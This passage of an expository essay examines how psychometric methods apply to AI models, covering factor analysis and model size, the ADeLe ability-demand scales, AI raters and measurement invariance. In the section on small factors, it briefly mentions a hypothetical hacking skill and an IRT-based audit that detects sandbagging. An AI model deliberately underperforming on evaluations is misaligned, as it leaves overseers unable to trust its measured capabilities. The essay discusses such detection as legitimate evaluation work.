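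Ilić and Gignac called the general factor "artificial general ability", but they left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning material that a model absorbed in training. Libraries show how achievement alone can produce a general factor. Large libraries have more books than small ones on both chemistry and medieval history, so the number of books on each subject correlates across libraries. A factor analysis would find a strong general factor even though libraries can't solve problems. Similarly, models that trained on more text could score higher on every subject just because they have seen more of the answers.

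To tell the two apart, researchers need problems that training data does little to help solve, such as puzzles with newly invented rules, and ideally models whose training data they know. If the general factor from ordinary benchmarks predicts which models solve the new puzzles, it reflects more than what each model absorbed in training. The ten models tested on Raven's matrices in the previous section showed almost no such relationship, but ten models are too few to settle the question.

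The distinction between ability and achievement is also not entirely sharp. A model trained on many worked solutions may have learned a method that works on new problems. Fleishman's definition requires only that an ability be fairly lasting and affect many tasks, so broad achievement could qualify. The distinction matters most when someone wants to predict how a model will perform on work very unlike its training data.

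### How much of the general factor is size?

An analyst can estimate how much model size contributes to a general factor by asking how strongly two tests would correlate among models of the same size. If the tests correlate at r₁₂ and their correlations with the logarithm of size are r₁ₛ and r₂ₛ, the answer is

r₁₂.ₛ = (r₁₂ − r₁ₛr₂ₛ) / √((1 − r₁ₛ²)(1 − r₂ₛ²))

For example, if two tests correlate at 0.64 and each correlates at 0.55 with model size, their correlation among models of equal size is (0.64 − 0.55²)/(1 − 0.55²), or about 0.48. Each test would have to correlate at 0.80 with size for size to account for the whole 0.64.

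Kearns found almost the same numbers in real data, the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 BBH tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score expected from each model's size. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% of the variance to 49%. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in individual tasks, less than the 64% needed to remove a correlation of 0.64. In Ilić and Gignac's study, size explained 25% of the variance in the general factor.

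So size contributes a good deal to the common variance, but most of that variance remains after its effect is removed. Scale could contribute more than this, because parameter count doesn't reflect how much data a model trained on. But removing the effect of size also removes any real ability that came with it, just as subtracting each generation's average does.

### The structured capabilities model

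Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is largely a proxy for model size. To test this, Kearns combines factor analysis with a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from a model's size or training, and calls the result the structured capabilities model.

The first step is to transform the scores. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, and on a multiple-choice task a model can score well above zero by guessing. If b is the accuracy and c is the score expected from guessing, the new score (apart from a change of scale for each task) is

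b′ = ln[(b − c) / (1 − b)]

On a task with two options, a rise from 95% to 99% now counts nearly four times as much as a rise from 60% to 64%.

Next, each model gets a list of five capabilities, f, which depend partly on its number of parameters, n:

f = w ln(n) + u

The coefficients in w say how quickly each capability grows with size, and u is the part that size doesn't explain, so two models of equal size can still differ. Finally, the capabilities determine the transformed scores through the usual factor equation:

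b′ = Λf + e

A plain factor model has no equation for size. The scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues include size, but their capabilities are estimated with principal components, which leave out the error term e.

Kearns compared versions of the factor model with and without the transformation and with and without size:

| Version | Largest shares of the explained variance | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, no size | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
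| Transformed scores, no size | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
| Transformed scores with size (structured capabilities) | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

In the first version, one factor dominates, and size explains 47% of the variance in it. In the last, that factor has split into two large ones. Kearns concludes that including size revealed the dominant factor as illusory, but the middle row shows that the factor had already split before size entered the model, so the transformation must be responsible. The three large factors in the final version still depend heavily on size, which explains between 38% and 55% of the variance in each. Since Kearns let the factors correlate, a general ability could still underlie them.

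Adding model size improved the Akaike information criterion, which balances fit against the number of parameters, from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better). Knowing a model's size therefore helps to explain its scores. But chi-square, which measures misfit, rose from 1,547 to 2,127. Adding size brings 14 extra constraints, because the statistical model assumes that size affects all 19 tasks only through the five capabilities. If that were exactly true, chi-square should have risen by about 14. In such a large sample even a small error raises chi-square a lot, and the overall fit is still acceptable, but size seems to affect some tasks in ways that the five capabilities don't capture.

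In the second experiment, Kearns hid each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden task to estimate how performance on it depended on those capabilities, and predicted the top 20% from that relationship. Averaged over all 19 tasks, the squared error on the transformed scale was 1.16 for structured capabilities, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for model size alone.

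Structured capabilities predicted 12 of the 19 tasks better than principal components did, but the difference isn't statistically significant, whether the test treats the two sets of errors as unrelated (p = 0.64) or compares them task by task (p of about 0.18). About 70% of the total advantage comes from one task, Temporal sequences. The principal components also came from raw scores and had no information about model size, so even a clear advantage wouldn't have shown which difference between the methods was responsible.

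The poor result for size is more informative, because if the general dimension in these scores were only a proxy for size, it should predict new tasks about as well as size does. That dimension, the first principal component, explained at least 73% of the variance in every run. In the run that hid Geometric shapes, it was the only component clearly related to the task, and the prediction error was 0.47, compared with 1.28 for size alone. So the general dimension carries a lot of information that parameter count doesn't.

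Kearns describes the three main capabilities by their tasks. The first covers simple counting, parsing and detecting sentiment. The second covers sarcasm, causal judgement and some reasoning. The third covers multi-step reasoning and keeping track of changes, and the tasks Temporal sequences and Tracking shuffled objects load highly on it. This third capability sounds very much like the ability to follow things that change during a long text.

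But each capability also starts to rise at a larger model size than the one before, so the third factor might just group the tasks that only large models can do, whatever those tasks require. The leaderboard's three complexity levels for Tracking shuffled objects offer a way to check this. The easiest level should load on the third factor with the harder ones if that factor is about tracking, but move to one of the other factors if it is about difficulty. Kearns merged the three levels into one score, so the analysis can't show which explanation is right. It also can't separate ability from format, because all 19 tasks were multiple-choice.

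### Tests designed for people

Giving AI models a test that psychologists have already validated on people may not avoid the naming problem. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

Part of their argument is that psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, when they choose its questions and estimate its loadings. An AI model doesn't come from that population, so the loadings may be different for it. The trait itself may not apply to models either, because theories of personality summarise regularities in how people think, feel and behave, and models may have other regularities. Comparing human and AI scores therefore requires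 measurement invariance, the condition that a test relates to the trait in the same way in both groups.

Sühr and colleagues also explain how easily a model can get human-like scores on a personality questionnaire. Suppose a questionnaire uses a scale from 1 to 5, and agreement counts towards extraversion on half the questions and against it on the other half. A model that always answers 4 gets a 4 on the first half and a 2 on the second, for an average of 3. Human averages for the Big Five personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 in one reference sample, so the model's score looks ordinary even if its answers had nothing to do with the questions.

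The factor structures of personality tests usually don't survive in models. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared people with three language models on two validated questionnaires and concluded that the traits may not exist in the models. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), the factors in model answers can reflect whether agreeing with an item raises or lowers a trait score, in which case the human trait names would be the wrong labels. *Personality Without Persons?* reports that four of the Big Five traits merged in language models, with correlations of 0.92 or more. Differences between models made up only 3% of the variance in scores, which left very little for factors to describe.

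A failed factor structure could also mean that the questionnaire is the wrong tool. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes research that replaced ratings with other evidence. One team inferred models' values from free-form text and largely reproduced the structure predicted by a theory of human values. Another added choices in detailed scenarios and found that personality traits correlated in ways that made sense. These results are a good reason not to conclude that a trait is absent just because one questionnaire didn't detect it.

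Personality questionnaires are also easy to criticize, because they have no right answers and developers train models to describe themselves in certain ways. Ability tests are harder to dismiss, because they show whether a model solved a difficult problem. But a high score may not imply the other things about a model that it implies about a person.

García-Hidalgo (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, tested whether models and people find the same questions hard, using the January 2026 exams that Spanish graduates take to specialise in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. Six versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude answered 839 questions under two prompts each, and the best result was 94.8%. If the models were just better than people at the same thing, they should mostly fail on the questions that people find hardest. A simulation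 based on this assumption predicted a correlation of 0.63 between human and model success rates on each question (presumably below 1 because the models made so few errors), but the actual correlation was 0.40. The models were particularly weak on questions with images. The study used only two developers' models and ran each setup once, but the gap between 0.63 and 0.40 is too large to come from the choice of questions alone.

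Results on other exams are similar. Säuberli (2025) compared the answers of 18 language models with those of people on reading, US history and economics questions, and found correlations that were not very strong, though higher for reading. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues searched a chemistry test and an entrance exam for individual questions on which the two groups differ even after allowing for their overall scores.

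### When prediction is enough

The main reply is that a score can be useful without meaning the same thing in models as in people. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, fits AI benchmark data well because both kinds of data are lists of right and wrong answers to questions of varying difficulty. The mathematics needs nothing more, so the fit doesn't depend on AI systems being like humans. Krumdick and colleagues, for example, made predictions for unseen tasks without assuming anything about how language models think.

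Simonsen (2026), in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, takes a position between the two sides. Aeroplanes and birds both fly, but by very different means. Speed and range are good measurements of a plane's flight, but they don't show that it flies the way a bird does. Similarly, we can use performance tests to learn about a model's behaviour, but tests designed to reveal the linguistic competence behind human performance can't support the same conclusions about a model.

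The predictive reply is correct but incomplete, because someone still has to show that the predictions work for AI. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compared models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour on realistic tasks. Sühr and colleagues cite it as evidence that these tests don't transfer to AI, because the scores ranked the models differently than their behaviour did.

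*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results from 11 frontier models and four behavioural tasks. The study compared Big Five questionnaires with questions about whether the model intended to do one specific thing. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, stated intentions matched behaviour about as well as they do in people, but Big Five scores did not. In separate conversations, stated intentions matched only behaviour that didn't depend much on the immediate prompt. Giving a model a persona made its self-descriptions more stable but didn't make its behaviour match them. A questionnaire can therefore predict behaviour in one setting and fail in another, so a developer would have to check it under the conditions in which the model will run.

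A medical exam doesn't test whether a candidate notices that a patient looks pale or remembers what another patient said ten minutes ago. Examiners can leave these abilities out because people who know enough medicine to pass usually have them or learn them in training. That link comes from experience with people, so it may not hold for AI models. A model's high score is good evidence that it will do well on similar questions, but any further conclusion needs its own evidence.

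### Small factors that matter

The hacking factor from the end of the previous section could pass all these checks and still be left out of a minimal profile. When factors are uncorrelated, a factor's share of the total variance is the sum of its squared loadings divided by the number of tasks. If the hacking skill affects two of the 50 tasks, each with a loading of 0.7, its share is 2 × 0.49 / 50, or about 2%. Adding 50 tasks on grammar and poetry would cut this to about 1%, and replacing 18 of the original tasks with similar hacking tasks would raise it to nearly 20%. The models and the danger are the same in every case, so the 2% mostly reflects how many hacking tasks the table includes.

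Rare skills are even easier to miss. Suppose only one model in 50 can carry out a certain attack. On the standardised scale, that model scores 7 on the task and the others score −0.14. Even if it is also two standard deviations above average in general ability, the correlation between general ability and the attack task is only 0.29. A safety team would want to know about this model more than any other, but an analyst would have good statistical reasons to discard it as an outlier, since a few extreme models can create a spurious factor, as may have happened in the study of 29 models.

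A rule based on variance treats all errors of the same size as equally serious, but dropping the hacking factor loses about half of the variance on the two tasks where a mistake could be worst. If every model had the hacking skill, there would be no hacking factor at all, just as there was no grammar factor in the earlier example.

Colour vision in electricians is a similar case. Most applicants have it, so it explains little of the difference between them, but an electrician who confuses two wires could be killed. O*NET's importance ratings can reflect this because they don't depend on how much people differ. An AI profile could do the same by choosing certain dimensions in advance for their possible consequences and measuring each with several purpose-built tasks.

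It also helps to check individual models, because factors that explain most of the differences between models can miss a serious weakness in one of them. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness and handling of contextual harm explain most of the variation between models on its safety benchmarks. A model that refused every harmful request except those about one kind of weapon could still look safe on all three. The paper also uses its statistical model to audit individual models, and finds that this can detect simple forms of sandbagging. A safety team could similarly look for answers that the factors predict badly, and read them before dismissing them as noise.

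## Rating which abilities a task demands

Factor analysis needs scores from many models to describe any one of them, and the description changes with the sample. Fleishman's rating scales avoid this problem because judges rate the task itself, so the ratings don't depend on who attempts it. If AI models' abilities were measured on the same scales, a company could compare a model's abilities with the demands of a job that no model had tried.

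The closest AI counterpart is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) and revised for *Nature* under the same title (2026). They rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales and tested 15 language models on the questions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reused the scales in a study of AI propensities, meaning how models tend to behave as opposed to what they can do.

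### The 18 scales

Eleven of the scales cover cognitive abilities, including attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, modelling other minds, and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences, and of everyday facts.

The last two scales rate features that make a question harder without requiring more of any ability. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the question has appeared on the internet or in textbooks. Volume is how long the question takes. Ten easy additions marked as a single question are harder to get entirely right than one, although the arithmetic is no more advanced. A 19th number, unguessability, is the chance of getting the question wrong by guessing. In the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, this comes from the number of answer options and needs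 no rater.

Each scale runs from 0 to 5+, with a description and three example questions for every level. To make levels comparable across scales, Zhou and colleagues used a rule of thumb about how rare it is for a person to solve such a question. If a fraction p of people can solve it, its level is the smallest whole number l for which

1 − (1 − p)^(10^l) ≥ 0.95

A question is at level l if a random group of 10^l people should include at least one solver 95% of the time. If one person in 1,000 can solve a question, a group of 1,000 includes a solver only 63% of the time, but a group of 10,000 almost always does, so the question is at level 4. For the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education.

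This is more precise than the "average person" in Fleishman's first pilot study, but the precision is partly illusory because nobody gave the questions to 10,000 people. The examples also don't always follow the rule. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Sally–Anne test may be at level 4 for modelling other minds, yet most five-year-olds pass it. The solver must realise that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she didn't see Anne move it.

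Level 4 is also meant to represent twice the demand of level 2, but the rule doesn't justify this. Each extra level means a tenth as many solvers, much as each extra point of earthquake magnitude means ten times more shaking. Differences between levels therefore have a clear meaning, but ratios of levels don't.

GPT-4o rated each question on each scale. For each rating, it received the rubric, reasoned step by step and gave a whole number from 0 to 5. This produced 289,944 ratings. People took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale, so the same work would have taken them about 3,000 to 6,000 hours.

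### From answers to an ability level

Suppose a researcher wants to know a model's level of natural-science knowledge. At each level of that scale, the researcher keeps only the questions on which no other scale has a higher rating. A question rated 3 for natural science and 5 for logic drops out, because a model that gets it wrong may have failed on the logic. The researcher then plots the share of correct answers at each level and fits a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. (Zhou and colleagues actually use the area under the curve, which is nearly the same number if the curve starts close to 100%.)

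For Llama-3.1-405B, 3,785 natural science questions pass this filter, and the model's ability is 4.3. It should therefore get about half of such questions right at a demand of 4.3, more at lower levels and fewer at higher ones. Its average accuracy on these questions is 62%. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions would pull that average below 40% but wouldn't change the curve of accuracy against demand. Adding stronger models to the study would change a factor score, but not the 4.3.

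The measured ability still depends on which questions are in the set. A question rated 3 for both natural science and logic passes the filter for both scales, so a model with poor logic can score low on natural science even if it knows the subject. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to such correlations between demands.

The top of the scale is another weak point. If a model gets 90% right at every level from 1 to 5, the data contain no 50% point. The fitted curve still reaches 50% because the procedure assumes that every model's success falls to zero at level 20, and weights this assumption heavily. An ability score of 7 or 8 is therefore mostly extrapolation. OpenAI's o1, the best of the 15 models, answered 84% of the questions correctly, and current models are much stronger. Zhou and colleagues propose adding levels 5 to 10, which would need harder questions and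 longer rubrics.

The 15 models were six from OpenAI, five Llama models, and four small Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled (trained on the output of its reasoning model R1). Larger models had more knowledge. Models that reason at length before answering were better at logical and quantitative reasoning, identifying relevant information, and modelling other minds. The last result rests on only about 300 questions. In both the Llama and the distilled families, the largest model was only slightly better than the second-largest on nearly every scale.

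The same ratings show which abilities a benchmark demands. A set of civil-service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning also rates considerably on most of the other scales. Several tests of reasoning about time contain only questions with similarly low demands, so they show little about how a model performs as such problems get harder.

### One question worked through

Zhou and colleagues give the full ratings for a question about a 58-year-old man that needs very advanced knowledge of applied science, the scale that includes medicine. They also give a formula for turning ratings into a forecast without training a predictor. For an invented model with an ability of 4 on every scale, the formula first subtracts each demand d from the ability a and converts the difference into a chance of success for that scale alone, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)).

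| Demand | Scales with this rating | Gap | Chance on each scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Abstraction, other minds, spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge, social science | 4 | 98% |
| 1 | Verbal expression, knowing one's limits | 3 | 95% |
| 2 | Attention, relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, formal science, volume | 2 | 88% |
| 3 | Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, atypicality | 1 | 73% |
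| 4 | Natural science | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | Applied science | −1 | 27% |

The second step combines the 18 chances with g, the chance of guessing the answer:

S = [(p₁^r + p₂^r + … + p₁₈^r + g^r) / 19]^(1/r)

The number r controls how much a single low value lowers the result. Zhou and colleagues tried three values of r, and 0.25 best separated successes from failures. If the question has no answer options, g is zero. The fourth roots of the 18 chances add up to 17.10. Dividing by 19 gives 0.900, and raising that to the fourth power gives a forecast of 66%.

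This seems too high for a model with only a 27% chance on the most important scale. If the model's applied-science ability drops from 4 to 2, its chance on that scale falls to 5%, but the forecast only falls to 62%, because 17 other scales outweigh it in the average. The forecast for an open question can't exceed 81% even for a model with unlimited ability, because the zero for guessing stays in the average. The formula is useful for ranking questions by difficulty, but its percentages shouldn't be taken literally, since they were off by about 11 points on average over the whole set.

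### Predicting results on new benchmarks

For their main forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest, which combines many decision trees, for each model. The forest uses a question's 18 ratings and its unguessability to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly. They evaluated these forecasts with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen question it answered incorrectly. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

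| Basis of the forecast | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 numbers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful numbers | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Language model trained on the question text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

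On familiar tasks, a predictor using the ratings did no better than a small language model trained to make the same predictions from the text. On benchmarks that neither had seen, the ratings-based predictor was clearly better, and its probabilities were off by 4 points on average, compared with 12 for the language model. Once the questions had ratings, training it took four seconds on a laptop chip, while training the language model took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

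The average combines very different results for different models. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to a shortage of very hard questions. If they are right, the method will be less useful for today's models until someone adds more of those questions.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a general audience, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting success on new tasks. The figure probably comes from the AUROC of 0.88 for predicting GPT-4o's success on familiar tasks, and AUROC is not the same as accuracy. GPT-4o got 71% of the questions right, so a predictor that always forecast success would have an accuracy of 71% and an AUROC of 0.5.

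### Are the 18 scales independent or minimal?

The table suggests that a much shorter list would predict almost as well. A single GPT-4o rating of difficulty, on a scale from 1 to 5, gives an AUROC of 0.70 on new benchmarks. Six of the 19 numbers raise it to 0.74, and the other 13 add less than 0.01. The six are unguessability and the ratings for knowing one's limits, formal science, abstraction, logical reasoning and identifying relevant information.

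Zhou and colleagues chose these six using the same data, which makes them look slightly better than they are. The best short list may also vary between models. Logical reasoning was the second most useful number for predicting the Llama models but was not in the top ten for the distilled ones. A predictor trained on only 20 benchmarks may be unable to make good use of the rarer demands, so a larger collection could justify a longer list.

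The independence of the scales is harder to judge. Zhou and colleagues count two scales as distinct if someone could write a question that is high on one and low on the other. As evidence, they report that correlations between ratings are mostly low or moderate, though two pairs exceed 0.8. But these correlations are across questions, so they don't show whether the abilities vary independently across models. A question can require logic and no history even if every model that is good at logic is also good at history. Fleishman's job ratings had the same limitation. To show that two abilities are independent, researchers would have to test many models on both, and 15 models are too few to separate 18 abilities.

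The distilled models provide some evidence that reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities. They reason well for their size but have little knowledge, while large models without long reasoning have a lot of knowledge but reason less well for their size. If a developer can raise reasoning that much without raising knowledge, a single general level doesn't adequately describe both.

Zhou and colleagues deliberately avoided factor analysis. They point out that Burnell and colleagues found three factors and, only months later, Ilić and Gignac found one, probably because the samples of models differed. This is a good reason not to tie a scale to one sample, but it doesn't justify skipping factor analysis as a check.

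### How the scales compare with Fleishman's

Committees partly shaped both lists, but Fleishman's team started from factor analyses. ADeLe started from 14 capabilities that researchers had drawn from human psychology, studies of animal cognition and AI research. Zhou and colleagues kept seven that apply to text, split some of them after several rounds of discussion, and added the knowledge scales because the others didn't cover what a model has learned.

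The example questions at each level correspond to the example tasks on Fleishman's scales, though the evidence that those tasks helped was mixed. Zhou and colleagues say that their examples helped GPT-4o a great deal. But more guidance did not always help, according to the *Nature* supplement. When they gave GPT-4o a written rubric for overall difficulty instead of just asking for a rating, the AUROC on new benchmarks fell from 0.70 to 0.66.

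To check the ratings, five people, all co-authors, rated 900 questions, 50 for each scale, with three people per question. They discussed the large disagreements and settled the rest by majority vote. Zhou and colleagues then compared the resulting consensus with GPT-4o's ratings using an index called r_WG:

r_WG = 1 − s² / 2.92

Here s² is the variance between raters on the same question, and 2.92 is the variance if raters picked one of the six levels at random. The average was 0.83 among the human raters before their discussion and 0.86 between GPT-4o and the panel's consensus. An average of 0.86 means that GPT-4o's ratings typically differed from the consensus by about 0.9 of a level.

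That figure isn't comparable to the reliability of Fleishman's single judges, though it looks far better, because r_WG doesn't account for how much the questions actually differ. If ratings are spread evenly over all six levels, an r_WG of 0.86 corresponds to a correlation of 0.86. If most questions are at similar levels and the ratings have a variance of only 0.7, the same amount of disagreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.42. For spatial reasoning, both the panel and GPT-4o gave 29 of the 50 questions a 0. Agreement is easy on such questions, as it was for Fleishman's judges when a task plainly didn't need an ability.

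GPT-4o also seems to share the human judges' main fault of finding abilities in tasks that hardly depended on them. The panel gave 22 of its 50 applied-science questions a 0. GPT-4o rated ten of those above 0, including seven at 2 or higher. We can't tell how many of these ratings are errors without knowing whether the panel or GPT-4o is right, but a profile built from them could overstate how many kinds of knowledge a benchmark requires.

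The ratings can also be checked against performance. For 17 of the 18 scales, success was lower on questions with higher demands, counting only questions where that scale had the highest rating or tied for it. Spatial reasoning was the exception, but the battery has few questions with high spatial demands, so this may be due more to the questions than to the scale.

### Do AI raters agree with one another?

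If GPT-4o's ratings reflect the questions, other models should produce similar ones. DeepSeek-V3's ratings agreed with the human panel nearly as well as GPT-4o's did, with an average r_WG of 0.83, and gave almost the same forecasts. A much smaller Llama model did somewhat worse at both.

A study from labour economics is less encouraging. Espinal Maya (2026), in *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rate from 0 to 100 how much generative AI could help with each of 18,796 tasks described in O*NET. Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated some of the same tasks, and all three models rated 114 of them.

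| Pair of raters | Correlation | Average difference in level |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet | 0.77 | 8 points |
| Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini | 0.41 | 17 points |
| Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini | 0.31 | 9 points |

With 114 tasks, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 0.77 and the other two correlations. The two Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet, probably have similar training, so they may share misconceptions as well as knowledge, and their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. They could still differ by about 35 points on a single task. Espinal Maya recommends using at least two models as raters. For checking accuracy, two models from different developers would be better than two from the same one.

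The wording of the question also affected the ratings. Espinal Maya tried four versions on 329 tasks. Differences between the tasks accounted for only 14% of the variance in ratings, the wording for 22%, and everything else for 64%. One version asked the reverse question, how resistant a task is to AI, which may have inflated the 22% and 64% figures. But the ratings from two of the versions that asked in the same direction had a rank correlation of only 0.45.

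These results probably overstate the problem for ADeLe. "How much can AI help?" is a vaguer question than "which of these six levels fits?", and raters can disagree about what AI can do as well as about the task. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model. DeepSeek's nearly identical forecasts are only partly reassuring, because Zhou and colleagues trained new predictors on its ratings, and a rater who always scored logic one level too high would have done just as well. The error would show only when someone measured a model's abilities with one rater's scores and compared them with a job that another rater had scored. Using the same rater for both would avoid this, as would checking that the two raters agree on levels as well as rankings.

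### What makes MMLU questions hard

Demand ratings assume that a reader can tell from a question what makes it difficult. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, tested a simple version of this assumption on the 14,042 multiple-choice questions of MMLU. They estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of 1,000 open models. The estimates were very stable, with a correlation of 0.99 between those from two separate halves of the models.

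Nine features of each question, measured with fixed rules, together explained 3.57% of the differences in difficulty. These features included the length of the question's chain of logical steps, the rarity of its words, the complexity of its sentences, and the share of names. In tests on held-out questions, the nine features explained about 7% of the differences for science and mathematics and 4% for other subjects. The question's subject alone, out of 57, explained 13.5%.

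Paquin and Jain also gave the questions and answer options to a small neural network that converts text into numbers, and predicted difficulty from those numbers. This explained 12.7% of the variation in difficulty. They treat that figure as a ceiling and conclude that no method could predict most of the difficulty from the text. Their conclusion is too strong, because their network couldn't have answered the questions, whereas a rater like GPT-4o can often work out the answer and spot what makes a question misleading. The low figures show that counting words and clauses is a poor way to measure demands.

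The result for subjects is a bigger concern for ADeLe. Its questions come from 20 different benchmarks, from school exams to olympiad mathematics, and about a third are from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's breakdown. Some of the forecasts' accuracy could come from distinguishing between kinds of question, without identifying what makes one question harder than another of the same kind. Comparing forecasts for questions within a single subject would show how much.

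Paquin and Jain also argue that MMLU mainly measures fact retrieval and that its overall score mixes this with a separable ability to reason. Their evidence that different subjects make different demands is modest. Names in a question were associated with greater difficulty in science and mathematics but not in other subjects, and only this one of the nine features had an effect that clearly differed between the two groups after a strict correction for the grouping of questions into subjects. The evidence for separate abilities is weaker still, because models' ability in science and mathematics correlated at 0.965 with their ability in the other subjects, leaving only about 7% of the variance in one independent of the other.

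### Lists from O*NET and from human psychology

Economists have applied Fleishman's own list to AI more directly. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) took O*NET's 52 abilities and had online workers judge which of them ten applications of AI, such as image recognition, relate to. This gives each ability j an exposure score A_j. An occupation's exposure is then the average

exposure = Σ A_j L_j I_j / Σ L_j I_j

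where L_j is the level of the ability that the occupation requires and I_j is its importance there. If an occupation depended on only two abilities, equally important and at equal levels, with exposures of 0.8 and 0.2, its exposure would be 0.5.

The score measures how closely AI research relates to a job, and it would be the same whether image recognition worked well or badly. Espinal Maya's ratings have a 0.79 correlation with this score across 207 occupations, so the two methods largely agree on which jobs AI is relevant to. A principal component analysis of 11 such measures found that one component explains 62% of the variance and another explains 15%. Each row of the data is an occupation, so the analysis describes how jobs differ and can't show which abilities vary separately in AI models.

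Tolan and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI*, used the 14 capabilities from which ADeLe later developed. According to Zhou and colleagues, the study recorded only whether each capability was needed for tasks drawn from worker surveys, occupational databases and AI benchmarks. This connects jobs with benchmarks through a common list, which a company would need to judge whether a model can check insurance claims. But a yes-or-no rating can't distinguish the demands of reading a claim form from those of interpreting an ambiguous policy.

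Other lists start from theories of human cognition or from expert judgement. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) takes ten broad abilities, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, working memory and speed, from the theory that grew out of Carroll's hierarchy. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total score. For the OECD's AI Capability Indicators (2025), experts developed nine five-level scales covering capabilities such as language, social interaction, creativity, vision and manipulation. The top level of each scale represents human-level performance.

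None of these lists comes from a factor analysis of AI scores. The most relevant test is Ilić and Gignac's, because the four abilities they looked for are close to four of the ten in *A Definition of AGI*. In their data, reading and writing merged with knowledge, so giving reading and writing one tenth of the score and knowledge another may count much of the same thing twice. Their test provides no evidence about vision, speed or memory.

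An ability that every model lacks is also worth including, even though no factor analysis would find it. In *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. A company that wanted a model to learn its procedures over several months would need to know about that score.

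## Testing whether dimensions hold across model families

A company that compares the ability profiles of a Claude model and a GPT model assumes that each number means the same thing for both. This assumption combines three claims:

- The families have the same dimensions.
- Each task depends on those dimensions to the same degree in every family.
- Two models with equal ability get equal scores on average, whichever family they come from.

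Psychologists check the same claims before they compare men with women or speakers of different languages. For example, the 1993 study of physical abilities tested the claim about dimensions and recovered six of Fleishman's abilities in both men and women. Many results for AI models bear on these claims, but very few studies test them directly.

### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

Each claim corresponds to part of the factor equation once the equation has an intercept. For a task that depends on one factor,

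x = τ + λf + e

where x is the score, f is the ability, λ is the loading and e is the leftover. The intercept τ (tau) is the expected score of a model with an ability of 0.

| Level of invariance | What must be equal in every family | What an analyst can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of factors and which tasks load on each | The general layout of abilities |
| Metric | Also the loadings, λ | The size of ability differences within each family |
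| Scalar | Also the intercepts, τ | Ability levels of models from different families |

Suppose a task has a loading of 0.8 in two model families, but an intercept of 0 in the first and 0.3 in the second. A model with an ability of 1 should then score 0.8 if it is in the first family and 1.1 if it is in the second. An analyst who used the first family's equation for both would estimate the second model's ability as 1.1/0.8, or about 1.4, rather than 1.

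Unequal loadings cause a different error. Suppose both families have an intercept of 0, but one has a loading of 0.8 and the other 0.4. A model with an ability of 1 would score 0.8 in the first family and 0.4 in the second, while a model with an ability of −1 would score −0.8 in the first and −0.4 in the second. The family with the lower loading therefore looks worse among strong models and better among weak ones.

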